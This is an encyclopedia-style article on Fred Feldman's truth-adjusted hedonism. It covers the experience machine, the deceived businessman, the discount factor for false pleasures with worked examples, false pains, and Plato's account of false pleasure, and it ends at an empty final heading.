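# Truth-adjusted hedonism and the value of pleasure taken in things that are not so

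## Hedonism, the experience machine and pleasure as an attitude

Truth-adjusted hedonism is a theory of welfare, or well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It holds that welfare consists in pleasure, but that a pleasure adds less to a person's welfare when the thing that pleases them is not so. A man who delights in his wife's love benefits less from his delight if she does not love him, even though the delight is just as strong. Fred Feldman (2004) formulated the view in *Pleasure and the Good Life* as one of several variants of hedonism, a much older theory. He had in mind readers who find hedonism attractive but cannot accept what it implies about people living under a perfect deception.

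### Hedonism about welfare

Hedonists about welfare hold that only pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it, and only pain is bad in itself. Feldman (2001), in *Hedonism*, counts such theories among the oldest and most popular theories of value, with discussions going back to Plato, Aristotle and Epicurus. Because their claim is about what is good in itself, hedonists can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. They hold that it does so only through the pleasure it causes or the pain it prevents.

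Hedonism about welfare is easy to confuse with two other claims. One is that people pursue only pleasure, which is a claim about motives and could be false even if pleasure were the only good. The other is that a pleasant life is a morally good one. Feldman asks about the life that is good for the person who lives it, and a hedonist can consistently say that a cruel man had a life high in welfare.

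In its simplest form, hedonism defines the raw amount of a pleasure or pain as its intensity multiplied by its duration, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. A pleasure of intensity 8 that lasts two hours has a raw amount of 16, and so does a pleasure of intensity 4 that lasts four hours. Nothing else about a pleasure affects the result, including where it came from, whether its source was admirable, or whether the person was right about what was going on.

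Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, explains the appeal of hedonism with the example of Silvio, who develops cancer shortly before he dies in a car accident. The tumours cause no symptoms and Silvio never learns of them. They make him less healthy, and health is an important good, but it seems wrong to say that his life went worse for him than if he had died in the same accident without cancer. An illness that never causes any pain or takes away any pleasure appears not to affect welfare. The hedonist proposes that the same is true of every other good, so that success, friendship and knowledge matter to a person's welfare only as far as they affect that person's pleasures and pains.

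Philosophers say that welfare supervenes on pleasure and pain if two lives cannot differ in welfare without also differing in pleasure or pain. Ben Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) similarly defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have been equally well and poorly off in their lives as wholes. Someone who thought pain good and pleasure bad could also accept this condition, an oddity that Bramble discusses.

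Pleasures and pains are mental states, so on the usual understanding of hedonism, welfare also supervenes on mental states. Some rival theories share this commitment, such as the view that a person does well by believing that their desires are satisfied, whether or not they are. The thought experiments that follow threaten all such theories.

### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

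The best known of these thought experiments is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks readers to imagine a device that can give its user any experience by stimulating the brain while the body floats in a tank. The user might have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe that it was really happening. In the original version, people choose two years of experiences at a time from a library, and come out briefly to choose the next batch. In his 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of the user's life.

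Nozick also added conditions to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. Users forget that they have plugged in, so knowing that their pleasures are artificial cannot spoil them. Everyone else has access to a machine, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others. His question is whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture, which it would be on any theory. If only a person's experiences matter to their welfare, the answer ought to be yes.

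Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. And the machine confines its users to a reality made by human beings. Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what was missing, including one that turns its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and one that brings about in the world whatever results they would have produced. These did not satisfy him either. He suggested that people perhaps want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

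Little of this is about false pleasure, the kind that truth-adjusted hedonists discount. Someone in the experience machine is wrong about nearly everything, but is also passive, alone and, if Nozick is right, without a definite character. A reader who refuses to plug in could be responding to any of these losses. A case where the deceived person goes on leading an ordinary life would help show whether the falsehood does any harm by itself.

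In 1989, Nozick wrote that few of us would want our children to have lives full of satisfactions that depended on deceptions they never detected. In his example, the children are proud of their art, but the critics who praise it laugh at them in private. Their partners have secret affairs, and their own children detest them. Such a person is "taking pleasure in things that aren't so". Nozick also observes that the deceived person takes pleasure in others' admiring his work, because he believes they do, and not merely in *thinking* that they admire it. This distinction is important for Feldman's theory.

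The American philosopher Shelly Kagan gave the case its familiar form in the 1990s, with a businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Weijers (2017) retells it as a comparison between two men, in conference slides that cite Kagan's book *Normative Ethics*. Both men die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving company and the respect of their community. One is right. The other man's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much from the company that it will soon be bankrupt. He never found out, and the two lives felt exactly the same from the inside. Which life would you prefer?

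Unlike someone in the experience machine, the businessman makes real decisions and has a real character, so his case comes closer to isolating the deception. It does not isolate it completely, because he lacks love as well as being wrong about having it, and someone might think that love is good for a person apart from any pleasure in it. On that view, he is missing one part of welfare, but his pleasures are worth as much as anyone else's.

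Berkovski calls the reasoning common to these cases the argument from illusion. It runs roughly as follows.

1. If hedonism is true, welfare supervenes on pleasure.
2. If welfare supervenes on pleasure, it supervenes on certain facts about the person's psychology.
3. If it supervenes on those psychological facts, a life without deception is no better than a perfectly deceived life with the same psychology.
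4. But the life without deception is better.
5. So hedonism is false.

Berkovski points out that this case has the same structure as Silvio's. In both, we hold the person's experiences constant and change a fact they never discover. Many people judge that an undiscovered tumour leaves welfare unchanged, yet many of them also judge that a wife's undiscovered infidelity lowers it. A hedonist can take this as a reason to distrust the judgment about infidelity. An opponent can reply that illness matters mainly because of how it feels, while people care about love for more than the feeling.

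Step 4 rests on a judgment about cases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of using it. The fact that most people prefer reality does not entail that it is good for them, just as the fact that most people value wealth does not entail that anyone ought to. A more careful critic of hedonism argues that the *best explanation* of the preference is that contact with reality is good for us. The strength of this argument depends on how plausible the rival explanations are, and some philosophers now attribute much of the preference to bias or to failures to imagine the case as described, based partly on surveys.

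A hedonist can resist the argument by rejecting step 4 and insisting that the two businessmen were equally well off. Truth-adjusted hedonists instead accept that the deceived man was worse off, but deny that pleasures that feel the same must contribute equally to welfare. They therefore need to explain how the two businessmen's pleasures differ, and Feldman's account of pleasure offers a way to do so.

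### Pleasure as an attitude

Feldman distinguishes sensory pleasures from attitudinal pleasure. Sensory pleasures are feelings, as warmth and itches are. A person has attitudinal pleasure when they are pleased about something, enjoy it, or are glad of it. Attitudinal pleasure has an object, the state of affairs that the person is pleased about. In this respect it resembles belief. A belief is always a belief that something is so, for example that the train is late, and in the same way someone is pleased that the train was on time.

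A person can have one of the two kinds of pleasure without the other. In an example of Feldman's, a motorcyclist is under so much anaesthetic that he feels nothing, yet he is glad to be alive. He has no pleasant sensations, but he is pleased about something. Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, says more generally that one can be delighted by something, or glad about it, without any feelings of pleasure. A person can also have a sensation that others find pleasant and not enjoy it. In the same paper, a beer-lover searches for years for a beer with a strange and wonderful taste. He finds it in a foreign bar, and it tastes just as it did but no longer pleases him.

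Feldman argues that attitudinal pleasure is the basic kind of pleasure, not just a second kind that hedonists should count alongside sensory pleasure. His reason is that the sensations we call pleasures have nothing in common as sensations. In a passage from the 2004 book, which Bramble quotes in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, Feldman compares the warm, drowsy feeling of sunbathing with the cold, bracing feeling of drinking beer on a hot day, and reports that the two feel nothing alike. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, he concludes that no feeling of "pleasure itself" is common to all these sensations.

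Feldman holds that both sensations are pleasant because the person takes attitudinal pleasure in having them. The sunbather is pleased at the time to be feeling the warmth, and the drinker is pleased to be feeling the cold. The sensations are as different as they seem, and what they share is this attitude toward them. It follows, according to a review of the 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that no sensation is a pleasure by its own nature, so the same warmth would not be a pleasure for someone indifferent to it. It also follows that a person of Stoic tastes, who has no sensory pleasures and is pleased to live that way, can have a good life by hedonist standards.

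Feldman also distinguishes being pleased about something for its own sake from being pleased about it because of something else. Suppose Bob is pleased that he will soon be at Lake Winnipesaukee, and not because of anything else he thinks the trip will bring. Feldman calls this intrinsic attitudinal pleasure. If Bob is also pleased that his car has started, but only because it will get him to the lake, that pleasure is extrinsic.

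Feldman counts only intrinsic attitudinal pleasure in his totals, and an example he uses against a desire-based theory of happiness shows why this is sensible. Bob understands how a car starts and Phyllis does not. As the engine turns over, Bob wants the relay, the starter motor, the choke and the ignition to work so that he can get under way. Phyllis just wants to get under way. The car starts and they are equally happy, but a theory that adds up every satisfied desire implies that Bob is about five times happier. Counting extrinsic pleasures would lead to the same absurd result. If Bob took pleasure of intensity 8 in each of the four parts working and in the departure, he would score 40 to Phyllis's 8, merely because he knows more about engines.

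In the 2007 paper, which is about happiness rather than welfare, Feldman gives each intrinsic pleasure a number for its intensity and each displeasure a negative number. He adds these up to get a person's happiness at a moment, and integrates over time to get the happiness of a day or a life. A hedonist about welfare can use the same calculation to measure how well the life went.

Some philosophers doubt that this attitude is what hedonists should have been talking about. Bramble finds it odd to call being pleased about something a pleasure, though he thinks it may bring pleasure with it. He also objects that theories which explain pleasure by our attitudes get the explanation backwards, since we like certain feelings because they are pleasant. Elinor Mason, in *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007), argues that pleasure with no feel to it is implausible, and suggests that Feldman could keep most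 of his theory by allowing that taking pleasure in something has a feel of its own. This change seems modest, because an attitude with a feel would still have an object, which is what truth-adjusted hedonists need.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a harder problem, taken from Elizabeth Anscombe. A person riding for exercise may be pleased that she is riding and yet not enjoy it. Feldman's account seems to equate enjoying an activity with being pleased that it is going on, so it would imply that she both has and lacks the same attitude towards the same fact. The reviewer also doubts that cheerful moods always have an object. If these criticisms are right, attitudinal pleasure is an important part of pleasure but not all of it. Feldman's account still covers the deceived businessman, though, because he is pleased about particular things: that his wife loves him, that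 his neighbours respect him and that his company is doing well.

If pleasure is an attitude, it has an object, which may or may not be the case. A hedonist can therefore discount pleasures taken in things that are not so. There would be no basis for this if pleasure were only a feeling like a sunbather's warmth, which is neither true nor false. When the businessman is pleased that his wife loves him, his pleasure is real and may be intense, but she does not love him. His luckier counterpart has a pleasure with the same object, intensity and duration, and his wife does love him.

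Treating pleasure as an attitude does not by itself make the deceived man worse off. If we count every intrinsic attitudinal pleasure at its full raw amount, the two men are still equally well off, and the argument from illusion still applies. But the hedonist can now let a pleasure's contribution to welfare depend on a difference between the two men's pleasures. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews regards this kind of appraisal as foreign to the hedonist tradition, which valued a pleasure for what it was like for the person who had it.

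## How the truth-adjusted rule works

Feldman developed truth-adjusted hedonism by modifying a simpler theory, Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, which counts every pleasure at its full amount. What the adjusted theory implies about deceived people depends heavily on how much it discounts pleasure taken in things that are not so, and on whether it also discounts their pains.

### Changing one clause

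Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism has three clauses. Heyns (2016), in *I Am Confident About My Friend*, takes them from Feldman's book, and in substance they are these:

1. Every episode of intrinsic attitudinal pleasure is good in itself, and every episode of intrinsic attitudinal pain is bad in itself.
2. An episode of pleasure is worth exactly the amount of pleasure in it. An episode of pain is worth minus the amount of pain in it.
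3. The values of these episodes settle the value of the whole life, so one life is better than another if and only if it has a greater net amount of intrinsic attitudinal pleasure.

Attitudinal pain is the negative counterpart of attitudinal pleasure. A person has it when they are sorry, upset or distressed that something is so.

An episode is a stretch of time during which someone is pleased or displeased about a particular thing. Kastell (2024), in *Robert Nozickin kokemuskone*, a Finnish thesis on the experience machine, retells an example of Feldman's. A neuroscientist invents a pill that removes all sensory pleasure and pain, and tests it on himself. Smells and tastes become neutral, and he is delighted that the pill works. When the effect lasts longer than expected, he starts to worry that he has permanently damaged his senses, and his delight eventually gives way to dismay. The episode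 of pleasure begins with his success and ends when displeasure takes over. Its intensity is his average level of pleasure over the episode, so if he averaged 6 for five hours, the raw amount is 30. Feldman admits that people may not be able to say when such an episode starts and stops, but points out that sensory pleasures are just as hard to time.

For truth-adjusted hedonism, Feldman keeps the first clause and rewrites the part of the second that deals with pleasure. An episode of pleasure is now worth its truth-adjusted amount. If I is the raw amount and n is the discount factor, then:

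- a pleasure contributes I if its object obtains;
- a pleasure contributes n × I if its object does not obtain.

Berkovski states the rule in nearly this form and notes that Feldman's wording differs slightly. In Berkovski's version, n is between 0 and 1 and substantially less than 1.

The third clause also needs some care. As Kastell gives it, it reads just as it did in the simpler theory, with lives compared by their net amounts of attitudinal pleasure. Taken literally, this would undo the change, because lives would again be ranked by raw amounts. The net amount has to be the amount after adjustment, since otherwise the discount would make no difference to how well anyone's life went. We can then write the welfare in a whole life as

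Welfare = T + (n × F) − P

where T is the total raw amount of true pleasure, F is the total raw amount of false pleasure, and P is the total amount of pain. Pain appears here at its full amount, which is how Feldman treats it according to Kastell, although other treatments are possible.

The discount lowers what a pleasure contributes to welfare without changing the pleasure itself. Berkovski's example is a tennis fan who is thrilled in 2008 to shake hands with a man he takes to be Roger Federer, and learns in 2009 that the man was a lookalike. The discovery does not change how strong the thrill was. But the thrill was taken in something that never happened, so under the truth-adjusted rule it was worth less from the start, and would have been worth just as little if he had never found out. Berkovski suggests that the adjustment might bring its value close to zero or even below it, but the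 formula cannot give a negative value, because a positive amount multiplied by a positive n is always positive. If the discovery makes the fan miserable, that is a new episode of pain in 2009.

A false pleasure is therefore worth less than an equal true one, but still more than no pleasure. Suppose the deceived businessman takes 8 units of pleasure a day in his wife's love, and n is 0.1. This adds 0.8 a day to his welfare. If he learns the truth and becomes as miserable as he was happy, the same part of his day lowers his welfare by 8. A truth-adjusted hedonist can say that the deception makes his life worse than his undeceived counterpart's without saying that he would benefit from learning the truth.

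### How much the size of the discount matters

Suppose one person lives outside the experience machine and has 100 units of pleasure, all of it in things that are so. Another lives on the machine and has 300 units, all of it false. Neither has any pain. Without a discount, the machine life is three times as good. With a discount, the machine life scores 300 × n, and the outside life still scores 100. The last column of the table gives 100/n, the amount of false pleasure, before the discount, that would match the outside life.

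| Discount factor (n) | Score of the machine life | Better life | False pleasure needed to match 100 true units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 300 | Machine | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | Machine | 200 |
| 1/3 | 100 | Neither | 300 |
| 0.1 | 30 | Outside | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Outside | No amount is enough |

Writers on the theory have used figures on both sides of the break-even point. Heyns illustrates the rule by counting true pleasures twice as much as false ones, so learning to skydive adds 10 units to a person's welfare in the real world and 5 on the machine. Kastell reports that Feldman multiplies true pleasures by 1 and false pleasures by 0.1, though none of the other writers attributes a particular figure to Feldman. With Heyns's figure, the machine life in the example is worth one and a half times as much as the outside life. With the one Kastell reports, it is worth less than a third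 as much. So someone could accept the truth-adjusted rule and still conclude that it is better to plug in.

As long as n is above 0, enough false pleasure can outweigh any given amount of true pleasure, even if the discount is severe. At n = 0.1, ten years of false pleasure are worth one year of equally intense true pleasure, so a machine life with more than 1,000 units would be better than an outside life worth 100. At n = 0.001, it would need more than 100,000 units. Readers of Nozick who think that no life on the machine could be better than a good ordinary life may find this hard to accept. A ceiling on the total that false pleasures can add to a life would avoid the result, but then the worth of a false pleasure would depend on how many others the person had already had.

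Setting n at 0 also avoids this problem, but creates a worse one. False pleasures would then be worth nothing, which contradicts the theory's first clause, that every episode of intrinsic attitudinal pleasure is good. A person could be delighted with their life from beginning to end, but if all their pleasures were false and they once had a toothache, their welfare would be below zero. They would be worse off than someone who spent the same years in a dreamless coma. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who adjusts happiness by a different method, objects to treating the solace people find in a comforting fantasy as worthless. Mathison (2018) discusses this objection in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* when comparing Sumner's theory with truth-adjusted hedonism. The objection applies to a factor of 0, but a factor of 0.1 gives the solace some weight, though perhaps less than Sumner would want.

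Few lives contain only true or only false pleasures. Some of the 300 units on the machine might be taken in things that are so, such as how a simulated meal tastes. If about 78 of them were, the machine life would equal the outside life at n = 0.1, since 78 plus a tenth of the remaining 222 is about 100. So the comparison depends on how many of the machine user's pleasures are false, as well as on n.

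### What could fix the discount factor

In principle, someone could find out how intense a pleasure is and how long it lasts, but examining the businessman's pleasure would not show whether n is 0.5 or 0.1. Kastell lists the weight of the facts among the theory's practical difficulties, along with timing episodes and averaging intensities, and observes that one could make it greater or smaller. But when the neuroscientist cannot say exactly when his delight ended, he is still trying to measure something. Choosing a value for n is a different kind of difficulty because it requires deciding how much truth matters.

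One way to set n is to work backwards from judgments about cases. If you think 100 units of true pleasure are better for a person than 300 units of false pleasure, your n must be below 1/3. If you also think 5,000 false units would be better than 100 true ones, it must be above 0.02. More comparisons could narrow the range. The unit of measurement doesn't matter, because doubling every score leaves the ratios unchanged. The method assumes that pleasure can be measured in ratios, so that one life can contain three times as much as another. It also assumes that people can judge such comparisons reliably, which is doubtful when nobody has lived either life.

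Mathison doubts that the same discount is right for every error. The businessman is wrong about whether his family loves him, and a large discount seems appropriate. A runner who is pleased to have come nineteenth, when she came twentieth, has made a tiny mistake, and Mathison thinks her pleasure should get a much smaller discount, if any. With a uniform factor of 0.1, her pleasure loses nine-tenths of its value, just as the businessman's does.

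A truth-adjusted hedonist could respond by letting n vary with the size of the error, so that it might be 0.99 for the runner and 0.1 for the businessman. This would require a way to measure how far a belief is from the truth, and distance alone may not be enough. If the runner had come second when she thought she had won, she would still be wrong by one place, but many people would regard this as a bigger mistake.

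People can also be mistaken because things are better than they believe. In another of Mathison's examples, Tina is happy to finish fourth in an Olympic race, her best result ever, without knowing that the three athletes ahead of her are about to lose their places for doping. Mathison uses the case against Sumner's theory, but a small change makes it a problem for a uniform discount on false pleasures. Suppose the officials have already disqualified the other three. Tina's pleasure in coming fourth is now false, since she has won, and a factor of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth of its raw amount. It seems strange that her pleasure should be worth so much less because she has done better than she thinks. Perhaps she is pleased to have finished at least fourth, in which case her pleasure is true.

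Mathison considers whether a pleasure should also be discounted less when the person had good reason for the false belief behind it. It seems unfair to treat someone who was carefully deceived like someone who ignored obvious evidence. But everything people on the experience machine see and hear supports their beliefs. If good reasons reduce the discount, their pleasures will be discounted least, even though their lives were supposed to show that a discount is needed.

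Kastell notes that some critics regard truth-adjusted hedonism as ad hoc, designed only to save hedonism from objections. The freedom to choose n makes this charge harder to answer, since anyone who judges the outside life to be better can get that result by picking a factor below 1/3. The theory can still be tested, however, because anyone who chooses n to fit one case has to accept what it implies about the others. A factor of 0.1 may look right for the machine but wrong for the runner. If n can vary from case to case without a principle, the theory is just a record of the judgments it was meant to explain.

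### False pains

So far, the rule reduces the value of false pleasures only. Suppose a truth-adjusted hedonist applied the same factor of 0.1 to false pains. A woman who wrongly believes that her children are dead feels anguish at intensity 10 for twenty hours, a raw amount of 200. A second woman feels the same anguish for the same time, but her children really are dead. The first woman's anguish would lower her welfare by 20, and the second woman's by 200.

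The difference would matter to anyone trying to help them. A nurse might have time to comfort only one of the women, without knowing which is mistaken. She could relieve the same amount of anguish in either. Under the symmetrical rule, comforting the bereaved woman would do ten times as much good, although the relief would feel the same to either woman.

Hedonists cannot defend this result by saying that the first woman's children are alive, so her life is going better than she thinks. She would be overjoyed to learn that they are alive, but hedonists can count their survival as a benefit to her only if it brings her pleasure, and at the moment it brings her none. Non-hedonists who think she is better off because her children are alive can still hold that her anguish is as bad for her as it would be if they were dead.

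Mathison argues for this last claim with two examples. In the first, Frank loves Jim and falls into a serious depression because he wrongly believes that Jim does not love him. Mathison thinks Frank is just as badly off as he would be if Jim really did not love him. Some readers may feel otherwise because they expect Frank to find out eventually, so Mathison asks them to suppose that he never does. In the second, Romeo finds Juliet, believes she has died, and kills himself. Mathison thinks his grief is equally bad for him whether she is dead or only sleeping.

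Both examples are directed at Sumner's theory, which adjusts a person's welfare towards what it would be if they were fully informed. Extending that theory to unhappiness in the same way would mean that Romeo's grief isn't bad for him at all, whereas multiplying by 0.1 would leave it a tenth as bad. But the examples also count against a fixed discount for false pains, because Mathison judges that the falsehood makes no difference to how bad the grief is.

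According to Kastell, Feldman also does not adjust the value of pain for truth. He imagines a compassionate person distressed by the belief that there is a famine in Somalia, and asks whether the distress would be any different if there were no famine. In the truth-adjusted theory, the value of an episode of pain depends only on how much pain it contains, while the value of a pleasure depends on truth as well as intensity and duration.

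This avoids the result about the two mothers, but it has an awkward consequence for deceived lives with both pleasure and pain. Suppose that the machine user has 50 units of false pain as well as 300 units of false pleasure. With a factor of 0.1 for pleasure and full weight for pain, the life scores 30 − 50, or −20. It contains six times as much pleasure as pain, but it is worse than nothing for the person living it. At this factor, a life of false pleasures has a positive score only if it contains more than ten times as much pleasure as pain. Many ordinary happy lives would probably not meet that standard. A larger n makes the result less severe. With n at 0.5, the same life scores 100, as much as the outside life.

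A compromise is to discount false pains less than false pleasures, multiplying them by a separate factor, m. If m is 0.5 and n stays at 0.1, the machine life just described scores 30 − 25, or 5, and the mistaken mother's anguish counts for 100 units instead of 200. Under this rule, she is still much less badly off than the bereaved mother because of a fact she doesn't know. Anyone who shares Mathison's judgment about Romeo will want m to be 1. The compromise also requires defending two numbers instead of one.

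Counting pain in full seems the best of these options, but it needs an explanation of why truth matters for pleasure and not for pain. Mathison presses the same point against Sumner, who requires people to be informed so that they assess the life they are actually living and not the one they imagine. If that is a good reason to discount the businessman's happiness, it seems an equally good reason to discount Frank's misery. Mathison concludes that if Sumner's theory has to treat the two cases alike, it would be better to drop the requirement. A truth-adjusted hedonist who discounts false pleasures for putting people out of touch with reality faces the same difficulty, because false pains do so too.

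There is some independent support for treating pleasure and pain differently. Mathison has the impression that it is easier to be made badly off than well off, and argues that we cannot automatically infer what is bad for people from a theory of what is good for them. Perhaps a person needs both pleasure and contact with reality to be very well off, while suffering alone is enough to make them badly off. Sumner says that pain on the experience machine is as bad as pain off it. These points make the asymmetry more plausible, but they do not explain it.

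### Feldman's attitude to the theory

The reviewer who raised Anscombe's riding example reports that Feldman constructed theories like the truth-adjusted one to satisfy objectors, and that he himself thought the deception cases needed no adjustment, because the objectors were judging the lives from an observer's point of view.

The truth-adjusted rule fits the aim of Feldman's 2004 book, which set out to show that some forms of hedonism evaluate human lives plausibly and that some views usually thought to oppose hedonism are equivalent to forms of it. For readers who agree with John Stuart Mill that intellectual pleasures are better than bodily ones, Feldman offers a version in which pleasures count for more when their objects rank higher on a scale. For those who think that truth matters, he offers the truth-adjusted version. For those who object to base or malicious pleasures, such as pleasure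 in another person's suffering, he offers Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism, which gives more weight to pleasure in things that deserve it, like something good or beautiful, and less to pleasure in something evil or ugly.

As Heyns explains, Feldman adjusts pains as well as pleasures in the desert-adjusted version. Pain at something evil is less bad than equally strong pain at something good. So Feldman was willing, at least in this version, to let the worth of a pain's object affect how bad the pain was, but he did not give truth the same role.

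Readers disagree about whether Feldman accepted the desert-adjusted version. Heyns says Feldman favoured it. The reviewer reports that Feldman was more sympathetic to it than to the others but did not adopt it, because he suspected that objectors were projecting their own tastes onto the people in the examples.

The disagreement may arise because "desert" can refer either to whether the object of a pleasure deserves to be enjoyed or to whether the person deserves to be happy. The reviewer says that Feldman did adjust for what people deserve, but only when evaluating whole worlds, where it may be better for innocent people to be happy than for wicked ones. That theory does not imply that a wicked person's pleasure is worth less to him, so it is not a theory of welfare. The reviewer's account is more detailed than Heyns's, and it gives Feldman's reason for not applying the adjustment to welfare.

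On either account, Feldman did not advocate the truth-adjusted theory, so the factor of 0.1 that Kastell reports is probably best understood as an illustration. Defending a particular figure is up to those who, unlike Feldman, think the deceived businessman is worse off.

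## When the object of a pleasure counts as false

Truth-adjusted hedonists can discount a pleasure only once they know what the person is pleased about and whether it is true. This is easy in the case of the deceived businessman, who is pleased that his wife loves him when she does not. It is harder with unfulfilled hopes, the pleasures of novels and daydreams, and the businessman's enjoyment of a family dinner that really takes place.

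### Plato's false hopes

The question of whether a pleasure can be false goes back at least to Plato's late dialogue *Philebus*, which Harold North Fowler translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 8* (1925). Protarchus, who defends pleasure, tells Socrates that when someone is pleased because of a false opinion, we call the opinion false, but "nobody would ever call the actual pleasure false".

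Socrates replies that a person with a mistaken opinion still really has an opinion, just as a person who is wrongly pleased still really feels pleasure. So the fact that a pleasure is real does not show that it can't be false. He explains how falsehood might get into a pleasure by comparing the soul to a book. A man sees something beside a rock under a tree and wonders what it is. He may conclude correctly that it is a man, or wrongly that it is a figure made by shepherds. Memory and perception write this conclusion in his soul, and a painter illustrates it, so if the writing is false, the picture is false too.

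The writer and the painter also deal with the future. Someone who expects to get a lot of gold has a picture in his soul of himself enjoying it, and he takes pleasure in the picture. If the gold never arrives, Socrates counts the pleasure as false. He adds that good people's pictures mostly come true, because the gods are their friends, while bad people's mostly do not.

Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Misappearing Pleasure*, sets out the argument in steps. What the man believes is false, so his state of believing it is false, so the picture based on the belief is false, and so is his pleasure in the picture. Wolfsdorf thinks every step is open to question, because a whole does not always share the properties of its parts. A carburettor regulates the flow of air and petrol into an engine, but that is not the function of the car. We could raise a similar doubt about the step from the picture to the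 pleasure, since a painting of a battle may be inaccurate, but it would be odd to call someone's enjoyment of it inaccurate.

Some interpreters think Plato's argument is stronger than this. Strohl, in *A Unified Interpretation of the Varieties of False Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, argues that vividly imagining the expected event is the pleasure. The pleasure then represents the gold as coming, so it can be false in its own right. Szaif, in *The Place of Flawed Pleasures in a Good Life*, favours a similar reading. Berkovski rejects the general idea that pleasures represent things. He says that a pleasure, unlike a thought, is not supposed to represent anything.

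Truth-adjusted hedonists do not have to settle this dispute, because their rule requires only that a pleasure has an object and that the object can fail to obtain. Protarchus could agree that the gold never came and still deny that the pleasure was false. Socrates says that someone who feels pleasure always really feels it, though it is sometimes "not based upon realities", which is close to what truth-adjusted hedonists mean by a false pleasure. But he suggests that falsehood is the only thing that makes a pleasure bad, whereas under the truth-adjusted rule a false pleasure is still good, just less good than a true one.

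Szaif also points out that the Greek word for "false" could mean illusory or fake, and that the *Philebus* discusses pleasures that are false in these other ways. In one case, someone mistakes a neutral state, neither pleasant nor painful, for a pleasant one. Szaif traces the idea to Plato's earlier *Republic*, where a sick man remembers health as pleasant when it was neutral. The truth-adjusted rule does not apply to this case, because there was no pleasure to discount. Many philosophers would also deny that people can be mistaken in this way about what they feel. Mehmet Erginel describes Plato's view as unpopular today, and quotes Terence Penelhum's remark that someone who is in no doubt that they are pleased is pleased.

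### Is the mistake in the pleasure or in the belief?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the relation between pleasure and belief in *Pleasure and Belief*, a 1959 symposium with Errol Bedford. Williams held that pleasure is "one mode or species of attention" (quoted in Goldstein 1979, *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*). He took this idea from Gilbert Ryle, who compared a child absorbed in a game to ink absorbed by blotting paper. Williams did not think attention was enough for pleasure, since unpleasant things can hold our attention too.

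A theory of this kind could support Protarchus. Attention is neither true nor false, even when it results from a false belief. The man absorbed in plans for spending his gold is mistaken in expecting it, but his absorption is not itself a mistake.

Goldstein rejects the attention theory, and his argument raises a more serious problem for truth-adjusted hedonists. Ryle had noted that nobody can enjoy music without noticing it. Goldstein replies that this does not make attention part of the pleasure. A noise can give someone a headache only if they hear it, but a headache is not a kind of attention, and hearing the noise is just a condition for getting one. Similarly, even if the man could not enjoy the prospect of gold without believing in it, the belief might be a condition for his pleasure rather than part of it.

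Suppose a man is pleased because he wrongly believes that gold is coming. If the belief only causes his pleasure, as a noise might cause a headache, then the pleasure is not about the gold. It has no object that could be true or false, so the truth-adjusted rule cannot be applied to it. The rule therefore depends on Feldman's view that the man is pleased *that* the gold is coming. Feldman can allow that the mistake is in the belief, as long as the pleasure has the same object as the belief.

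### Cheesecake and handshakes

Berkovski gives a case where the object of a pleasure is not obvious. Someone who loves cheesecake and can't stand chicken enjoys a dessert that looks and tastes like cheesecake, then learns that it was made out of chicken. He may have been pleased to be having that taste, in which case his pleasure was true, because he was having it, and people can hardly be deceived about how things taste to them. Or he may have been pleased to be eating cheesecake, in which case his pleasure was false. If the raw amount of the pleasure was 10 and the discount factor for false pleasures is 0.1, the dessert added 10 to his welfare in the first case and 1 in the second.

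One way to find out is to ask what he would have enjoyed in slightly different circumstances. Skidelsky, in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, suggests this method for babies and animals, who cannot tell us what pleases them. To find out whether a dog is happy to be going for a walk, or only to be going for a walk in the woods, we can take it somewhere else. We could likewise serve the man an imitation made from something he doesn't mind, tell him what it is, and see whether he enjoys it as much. Telling him about the chicken would be a worse test, because his disgust might spoil the dessert even if he had cared only about the taste.

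He may enjoy both. If 6 of the 10 units were pleasure in the taste and 4 were pleasure in eating cheesecake, the dessert was worth 6 + 0.4, or 6.4. But he might be unable to say what the proportions were, and choosing n is already difficult.

The tennis fan who shook hands with a Federer lookalike is a simpler case, because Berkovski specifies that the fan has no interest in meeting lookalikes and doesn't enjoy the feeling of shaking hands. The fan is pleased to be shaking Federer's hand, but he isn't shaking it. He is also pleased to be shaking the hand of the man in front of him, which he really is doing. That doesn't make his pleasure true, since he is pleased about the man only as Federer.

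Berkovski relates this to a distinction between wide and narrow content. In the wide sense, what a person experiences depends on what is there, so the fan never experienced Federer's handshake. In the narrow sense, it depends only on how things are from the inside, so his experience was the same as it would have been with Federer. If we described every object in the wide sense, the fan's pleasure would be pleasure in shaking a lookalike's hand, and such deceptions would never produce false pleasures. Truth-adjusted hedonists therefore have to identify the object by how the person thinks of it, and then ask whether the world matches. Philosophers disagree, however, about what the thoughts of someone inside a simulation refer to.

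### Whether pleasure requires belief

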